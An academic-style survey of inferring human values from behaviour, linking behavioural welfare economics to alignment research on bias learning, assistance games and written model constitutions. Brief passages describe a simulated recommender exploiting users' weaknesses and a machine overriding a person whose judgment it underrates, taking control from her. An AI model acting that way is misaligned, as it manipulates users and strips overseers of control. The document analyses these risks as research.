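Robert Sugden would rather economists not rank people's options for them, such as cake and fruit. In his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, he directs economists' advice to citizens deciding what rules to live under, rather than to a planner who wants to make them better off. According to Thoma's summary in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020), Sugden counts a change as an improvement for someone if she keeps all her existing options and gains at least one more. An economist can apply this test without knowing what she prefers or whether she is consistent.

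Sugden's criterion favours opening a bakery on the dieter's way home, provided she loses no other option. Kőszegi and Rabin's dieter, who spends the evening thinking about the cake she didn't buy, would be happier without the bakery. Sugden accepts such results, and in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* he defends putting opportunity before welfare. His criterion can't rank the alternatives in some other decisions, such as whether to move the cake to the front of the counter, which leaves her options unchanged, or whether to replace it with fruit, which adds one option and removes another.

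Bernheim and Rangel's criterion gives no ranking of cake and fruit either, and Infante and colleagues called it "rather unhelpful" for that reason. They also counted it as a form of purification, since it uses only the rankings that stay the same when the context changes. Bernheim answers that a range can be useful. An economist who knows that a mug is worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to someone can still reject a policy that would make that person pay $9 for it. He also denies that unambiguous choices reveal a hidden, fixed preference. He thinks people have attitudes to features of their options, such as taste and cost, and combine these attitudes into a preference only when they need to choose.

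Thoma develops this into a defence of the criterion. She agrees with much of Sugden's criticism of hidden preferences. If these preferences are real mental states, everyone who makes Allais's choices is acting against their own judgment, which is hard to believe. If they are what someone would want in ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what that person wants now. A person who already knew everything might not want to read, but that is no reason to take away an ignorant person's books. Thoma proposes that welfare depends on the more basic desires from which people construct their preferences, and that these desires are often too vague to settle every choice.

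For example, suppose Joe scores each food in a cafeteria for taste and for health, and his desires determine only that the weight on taste is between 40% and 70%.

| Food | Taste | Health | Score with 40% on taste | Score with 70% on taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Fruit | 4 | 7 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Stale sandwich | 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Joe thinks about taste when the cake is at the front and about health when the fruit is. His desires don't settle which to choose, so either choice is reasonable. He never chooses the sandwich over either food because both beat it at every weight in the range. On this account, neither Joe nor SuperReasoner needs a complete ranking, and a choice that stays the same in every context is good evidence of what serves Joe's desires. A choice that changes with the context shows that those desires are vague.

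The defence is persuasive for Joe, whose choices vary because he is torn. It works less well when choices vary for another reason. If seeing cake at the front made him forget that he was diabetic, his choice would not be a reasonable way to weigh taste against health, and an economist would have to discard it. Joe could also choose the same food in every context because he was always wrong about it. For such cases, Thoma relies on Bernheim's rule that economists should discard a choice only if the person misunderstood her options and would have chosen differently had she understood them. The second condition concerns a choice she never made, so an economist has to infer it from other choices or from a model of how she decides.

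Thoma also raises an objection to her own position, on which an economist respects what people ultimately want but may overrule their view of how to get it. If economists should respect people's aims because people are entitled to run their own lives, even badly, it isn't clear why that entitlement doesn't also cover their choice of means. The objection applies to a government that bans the cake because most buyers have misread the label, but not to a friend who tells the dieter that the label is wrong, because the dieter still makes the decision.

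## Which added assumptions or evidence could settle what a person values

An economist who discards some of a person's choices as mistakes is adding a judgment to the behavioural record. Alignment researchers also have to add something, because behaviour alone is compatible with every reward function. Some add assumptions about how people make mistakes. Others collect more evidence, such as people's corrections, their hesitations or how their brains work. But researchers usually have to combine this evidence with a further assumption before they can infer anything about a person's values.

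### Learning how someone makes mistakes

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn from data how a person plans, instead of listing her biases in advance. They accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that this is impossible without assumptions, and looked for weak ones. They first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. That isn't enough, since someone who always pursues the opposite of what she wants also plans the same way every time. So they added a second assumption, either that the observer knows what she wanted in some of the tasks or that she is close to rational.

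Tasks in which an observer knows what a person wants can help him infer what she wants in other tasks. Suppose he knows that the woman who eats salad or cake on Monday and Tuesday wanted salad on both days last week, but ate salad and then cake. He then knows what her planner does with one of the four rankings, which leaves 64 of the 256 planners. This week she eats the same meals, but he doesn't know what she wants. All 64 planners fit if she wanted salad on both days, but only 16 fit under each of the other rankings. The probability that she wanted salad on both days therefore rises from 25% to 57%. He could learn more by also assuming that her planner follows a simple rule, such as giving in on Tuesdays.

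Shah and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people walking around small grids. Some were rational, while others discounted hyperbolically, looked only a few steps ahead or misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of them also chose noisily. The researchers used a neural network to represent the planner and measured how much reward a machine would collect if it planned with the inferred rewards.

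| Planner behind the inference | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Started as rational, then adjusted to fit behaviour | 86.4% |
| Started at random, then adjusted to fit behaviour | 2.6% |

The network that started at random predicted behaviour best. When the simulated person was rational, it predicted 72% of her moves in new grids, compared with 64% for the network that started as rational. But the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. The useful results came from assuming that people are nearly rational, and the researchers would have picked the wrong network if they had chosen by predictive accuracy.

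Learning the planner also introduced error, because the neural network only approximated planning. With a perfectly rational person, an exact planner led to 98% of the maximum reward and the learned one to 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases, but their detailed results are more mixed. With naive hyperbolic discounters who chose without noise, the exact planner led to 96% of the maximum reward and the learned one to 91%, although the exact planner made no allowance for their bias. When the same people also chose noisily, the exact planner led to only 48%, compared with 98.5% for the learned one.

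Both extra assumptions are normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. An experimenter can make the first plausible by telling people what to aim for, but the observer must then assume that people make the same mistakes when choosing their own aims. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. For example, someone who always underestimates how long her work will take may be a good judge of what to eat.

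Gorman and Armstrong worry instead that a machine could exploit the weaknesses it learns about. In their simulation of video recommendations, a system that began by knowing only users' preferences did the least harm at first, but more as it discovered their weaknesses. They conclude that it is safer for a machine to learn values directly than to learn biases and deduce values from behaviour.

### When the right answer is uncertain

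A person's decisions can reveal more about her values when she doesn't know which option is right. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, give the example of a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. With a perfect test, she would treat every patient who was having a heart attack and nobody else, as would almost any other doctor, so her decisions would not reveal how she weighs a missed heart attack against needless treatment.

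Without a perfect test, a doctor does best to treat a patient when the probability of a heart attack is at least c. Here c is how bad she considers needless treatment and 1 − c is how bad she considers a missed heart attack, scaled so that the two add up to 1. If she follows this rule and starts treating at 20%, she regards a missed heart attack as four times as bad as needless treatment.

Laidlaw and Russell prove that, to estimate c to within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

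ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (pε) decisions,

where p measures how common patients close to her threshold are. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. With a perfect test there would be no patients near the threshold, and no number of decisions would be enough.

The method also works despite some systematic errors. A hurried doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. An observer who knows this can calculate the probability of a heart attack from those two measurements and find her threshold as before. If he doesn't know what she looks at, he can still find her threshold under a further technical condition, but the number of decisions he needs grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

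He has to assume that she prefers right decisions to wrong ones, which rules out a contrary planner, and that she makes the best use of whatever information she considers. Suppose she regards the two errors as equally bad but treats patients with a 20% risk because she thinks their risk is 50%. She would make the same decisions as a colleague who judges the risk correctly and regards a missed heart attack as four times as bad as the other error. If he assumed only that her decisions are close to the best available, he could not determine c even with unlimited data.

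### Words, corrections and hesitation

The obvious way to learn what someone wants is to ask her, but instructions leave a lot out. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gives the example of a robot that is told to pay a bill and immediately pays it from the person's current account, when she wanted to schedule the payment for later and use a credit card. The paper proposes giving a language model her plan as well as her goal, and letting it ask questions. In the study, a second language model stood in for the person. Questions suit this problem because she knows how she wants to pay, whereas the dieter may not have an answer ready if asked whether she really wants cake.

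Corrections are often more convincing evidence of what a person values than first choices. If someone deletes a machine-written sentence and types another, most people would infer that she prefers her own. This assumes that the later action is the considered one. If a dieter takes a cake out of her basket, walks to the till and goes back for it, the same rule implies that she wants the cake, even if she went back on impulse.

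How long people take to choose can reveal how strong their preferences are. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a form of the *drift-diffusion model* from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence for two options until she has enough for one of them. The stronger her preference, the faster the evidence builds up. If v is the strength of her preference and a is the amount of evidence she needs, then in the simplest version

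probability of choosing the option she prefers = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2av))

average time = (a ÷ v) × (1 − e^(−2av)) ÷ (1 + e^(−2av)).

Suppose Carol and Dana both choose tea over coffee 88% of the time, but Carol takes 0.76 seconds on average and Dana takes 3.05. The model fits Carol with a = 1 and v = 1, and Dana with a = 2 and v = 0.5, so Carol prefers tea twice as strongly and Dana is more careful. An observer who recorded only their choices could not have told them apart. The comparison still assumes that the evidence is equally noisy for both women, so the problem of the noise scale remains in a different form.

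Response times help most when preferences are strong, because people then choose the same option almost every time and their choices reveal little about how strong the preference is. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) extends the method to neural-network reward models of the kind used to train chatbots, and *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to learn the strength of preferences. Both rely on the assumption that a quick choice indicates a strong preference. But the dieter might reach for the cake quickly out of habit, and take months to decide on a job offer that matters far more to her.

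### Alice's two algorithms

When Alice calls Bob's bet in poker, she might want to win his money or to flatter him by losing. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each motive. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Her cards are strong and Bob looks confident, so both programs call. Anyone who could read the program she was running would know which motive she had.

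This works only if the reader knows what the parts of the program stand for. Suppose the number labelled "chance of winning" in the second program is really her chance of losing. The program then calls when she is unlikely to lose, so it describes someone who wants the money. Alice's brain has no labels, so a neuroscientist would have to work out what each pattern of activity represents, perhaps by finding out when it occurs. The neuroscientist would also need a theory of what makes one pattern a wish and another a craving or a worry about what other people think. Experiments could help with the first task, but the second depends partly on what we mean by wanting something.

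Armstrong set out a longer programme in his 2019 research agenda, *Synthesising a human's preferences into a utility function*. He starts with the comparisons people make in their own mental models, which he calls *partial preferences*. The dieter might imagine arriving home with a cake or without one, and judge the second better. He proposes finding many such comparisons, weighting them and combining them into a utility function. Where they conflict, her preferences about her own preferences can help, so her wish not to be tempted by cake would count.

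Somebody still has to choose the weights and decide what happens when a person's views about their own preferences conflict. Gorman and Armstrong give one possible rule, that moral values matter more than tastes. Armstrong aims for a good enough result and doesn't claim that there is a single correct way to make these choices, but he thinks designers should make them deliberately.

### The principle of charity

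The American philosopher Donald Davidson had addressed a similar problem in 1973, when he asked how anyone could interpret a speaker of a completely unknown language. Suppose a man often utters a certain sentence when it rains. To work out what it means, an interpreter has to know what he believes about the weather, but she can't learn that until she understands his sentences. Davidson's answer, the *principle of charity*, was that she should assume most of his beliefs are true, as far as she can judge, and work out the meanings from there.

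David Lewis extended the problem to desires in 1974. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what happens in his brain, and must work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. One of Lewis's principles is to interpret Karl as rational, so that his beliefs and desires explain his actions. Another, his version of the principle of charity, is to interpret Karl as believing and wanting what he should, given his life so far, while allowing for the errors his experience would lead us to expect.

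Lewis argued in 1983 that an interpretation can fit a person's behaviour without being sensible. If we attribute sufficiently strange beliefs to an ordinary person, we can also attribute to them a basic craving for a saucer of mud. He thought further principles of charity were needed to exclude such interpretations. Armstrong and Mindermann made a similar argument 35 years later, although they varied the whole planner, while Lewis varied people's beliefs.

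Davidson held that charity is a condition of treating someone as having beliefs and desires at all. If he was right, it makes no sense to say that a woman always acts against everything she wants, because nothing would make those the things she wants. This is probably the best answer to the contrary planner. It doesn't help much with the dieter, who is recognisably rational whether the cake was a treat or a lapse.

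Charity can also mislead an interpreter. In Richard Grandy's 1973 example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man he can see is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher, but a philosopher is drinking a martini out in the garden. If we tried to make Paul's statement true, we would take him to be talking about someone he had never seen. Grandy instead proposed a *principle of humanity*, under which we attribute the beliefs we would have in the other person's place. This gives the right answer about Paul, and about the dieter who believed the wrong label. But an interpreter who has never been tempted by cake may be bad at imagining herself in the dieter's place.

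Davidson accepted that several interpretations might remain, and compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers. The analogy fails if one interpretation implies that a friend should warn the dieter about the cake and another implies that he should leave her alone.

### Language models as judges of mistakes

Gorman and Armstrong point out that many normative assumptions are too obvious for people to state. For example, someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that is not a good thing. Gorman and Armstrong thought a full list would be impractical to write. Language models offer a possible shortcut, because they learn from large amounts of text in which people explain and criticise each other's behaviour. A designer could describe the dieter's evening to a model and ask whether she made a mistake.

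Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested whether language models interpret choices as people do. They used an earlier experiment in which people saw 47 choices between sets of sweets, or between sets of electric shocks, and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. Giving up two sweets to get one suggests that someone likes it a lot, but accepting one shock to avoid two doesn't. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its rankings correlated with people's at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks.

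The models were much worse at predicting what people do. Across almost 10,000 pairs of gambles, GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always picking the higher average payoff, while people's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48. The models had apparently picked up the common human error of overestimating how rational other people are. A machine that relied on the models' judgments would tend to interpret people's mistakes as what they wanted.

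The models in that study date from 2024, but later work suggests that the problem has not disappeared. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, used more than 10,000 decisions by real people to compare 120 models with versions of the same models trained to match human preferences. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining, the original models predicted people better by a ratio of nearly ten to one. The trained versions did better on lotteries and one-round textbook games, where people are more likely to behave as theory recommends. Training a model to give answers people approve of seems to shift its predictions towards how people are supposed to behave.

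Models' own choices are separate from their predictions about people. Bini, Cong, Huang and Jin (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational ones in tasks about beliefs. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that models copy human biases even from texts that explicitly describe them as biases, so a scientific paper about an error may make a model more likely to commit it. A model might still identify the error in someone else, as psychologists who study biases do, but designers can't assume it will.

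Even a model that reproduced human judgments perfectly would not answer the original question, because it would only be an easier way to get the human guesses that Evans and colleagues used as their standard. It would also hide disagreements like the one Joan Miller found between Americans and Indians, because we couldn't tell from a single answer whose view of mistakes it reflects.

### Machines that stay uncertain

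In 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proposed what researchers now call an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows. Because the machine is unsure what she wants, it has a reason to watch her, ask questions and let her switch it off.

Suppose a machine assigns a plan a 60% chance of being worth 10 to a woman and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. If the machine lets her decide and she is never wrong, she will stop the plan whenever it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she decides wrongly 30% of the time, deferring is worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 3, which is still better than going ahead. If she is wrong half the time, deferring is worth only 1, so going ahead without her is better. If the machine assigned a 90% chance to the plan being good, going ahead would be better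 even if she were wrong only 20% of the time.

The machine therefore needs an estimate of how often she is wrong, which it can't infer from behaviour alone. If it underestimates her judgment, it will override her when it shouldn't. Smitha Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robot that serves people well should not blindly obey an irrational person. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that such a robot would take control away from her.

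Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a machine will always defer to a fully rational person. It will remain under the supervision of a person with limited rationality only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility function. They also show that a rational person can look irrational. If she can't rank two options but has to pick one, she may pick the other next time, and the machine will treat the change as an error. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people say that two options are incomparable.

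Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very simple settings. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses they had in mind. If it made the walls too tall and the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and broke the others. Players needed significantly fewer actions with its help and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

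To train it, the researchers needed a model of how people build. Models based on perfect or noisy rationality predicted real players badly. Working alone, these models finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, while people finished 42%. A model that combined planning with imitation of five real players came much closer. The researchers could fit it because they had shown those players a transparent blueprint of the house to build. In effect, they used Shah and colleagues' assumption of known rewards, which was clearly true in that setting but is not available for the dieter, because nobody has an equivalent record of what the dieter wants.

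*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what a machine learns from a person's action depends on everything she might have done under other goals, so an error anywhere in the policy it assumes for her can distort the inference. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) avoids some of this difficulty by letting the assistant observe the reward after each round. For the dieter, that would mean measuring how good each evening had been for her, which is what the observer was trying to find out.

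Each of these proposals could still go wrong with the dieter, in a different way.

| What the observer adds | What he has to assume | How he could misjudge the dieter |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with known goals | She makes the same mistakes elsewhere | She is disciplined at work but not in bakeries |
| A starting point near rationality | She usually gets what she wants | She gives in most evenings |
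| Decisions under uncertainty | She judges the odds well from what she notices | She overestimates the harm one slice will do |
| Statements and corrections | Her later or more explicit view is the right one | She says she regrets the cake because she thinks she ought to |
| Response times | Quick choices reflect strong preferences | She buys cake out of habit |
| The workings of her brain | He can tell a wish from a craving | He counts the craving as a wish |
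| A language model's opinion | Common views of mistakes apply to her | Most dieters would regret the cake, but she doesn't |

### Changing the target

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan argued in 2023 that algorithms often predict one thing when their designers hope for another. A social media company predicts clicks but hopes to find out what people like. A hospital might train a system on radiologists' diagnoses, including those they made when tired, and hope to capture their considered judgment. Kleinberg and colleagues call these *inversion problems*, because the designer has to work backwards from behaviour to a mental state, and they recommend using psychology to do it. This is good advice, but a psychological model of how mental states produce clicks is a planner, so it needs support from something other than the clicks.

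*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further, arguing that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its social role instead of trying to satisfy anyone's preferences. The people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. For example, a general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would. Learning a reward function may still suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh all their values on one scale.

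A good assistant would presumably tell the dieter that the label is wrong, remind her of her diet if she had asked it to, and otherwise let her buy what she likes. It could do all this without deciding whether cake is better for her than fruit. The approach therefore makes it less important to infer what a person values where there are clear standards.

Another reason to change the target, offered by psychologists, is that people may form many preferences only when they choose. In a 1990 article on preference reversals, Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler compared three views of preference to three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. If, as in the third view, Lichtenstein and Slovic's student had no preference until he chose, an adviser could only try to give him a fair way of making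 up his mind. A machine that decides how to present the options would then help create the preference it is supposed to serve.

Defenders of the preference-based approach can reasonably reply that preferences can cover more than cake and fruit. The dieter may prefer to make her own decisions, to have honest advice, or to live in a society where assistants follow agreed rules. If the people affected by a system are to negotiate its standards, someone has to find out what they want from the negotiation, and their votes and statements are behaviour too. A role also leaves gaps that only knowledge of the person can fill. An assistant booking a holiday, for example, has to know whether the customer likes beaches.

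The approach also does not have to assume that a person can rank every option. Benavoli and colleagues keep preferences as the machine's target while allowing some options to be incomparable, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* itself lists ranges of utilities as one way to represent such gaps. The stronger disagreement is about which should prevail when the dieter's preferences conflict with the standards of a good assistant. Someone who believes in preferences needs a reason to follow the standards, and someone who believes in standards needs a reason to overrule her, but more data about her behaviour would not supply either.

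### Human comparisons and written principles

These problems also arise when developers train chatbots on human comparisons. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) notes that the method assumes people compare answers rationally and in line with their long-term objectives, although incomplete information, framing and the order of the options can influence their choices. Raters usually have to pick one answer as better, so a choice between two answers they can't compare looks the same as a real preference.

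Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. In 2022 Anthropic introduced *constitutional AI*, in which a model criticises and compares answers using a list of written principles. The results replace some of the human ratings in its training. In January 2026 the company published a much longer constitution for its Claude models, which it uses to produce training examples and rank possible answers. OpenAI has published and repeatedly revised a similar document, the Model Spec.

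OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution openly state many of the normative assumptions that other methods leave implicit in the data. The Model Spec forbids sycophancy, so OpenAI's models should not flatter a user even if she rewards them with a thumbs-up. Under the constitution, Claude should consider what users ask for, the goals behind their requests, their right to make their own decisions and their long-term well-being. Anthropic considers it acceptable for someone to rely on Claude if she would endorse doing so on reflection. No company could have derived these rules from a record of clicks, and critics can read and dispute them.

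Written rules can also protect people whom a machine judges to be irrational, because the rules needn't depend on an estimate of how often people are wrong. In an assistance game, the machine defers only while it rates the person's judgment highly enough. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving an instruction to shut down absolute priority, so that no benefit from continuing a task could outweigh it. Anthropic's constitution likewise gives very high priority to not undermining human oversight, partly because training might have given Claude mistaken values without anyone noticing.

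A model still has to apply the principles to someone when its only evidence about her is what she says. If the dieter asks for a chocolate cake recipe, Claude should respect her decision and also care about her long-term well-being. If she mentioned her diet an hour earlier, Claude has to judge whether she has changed her mind, is planning a treat or is about to do something she will regret. Claude can ask her, but she may not know which of these is true.
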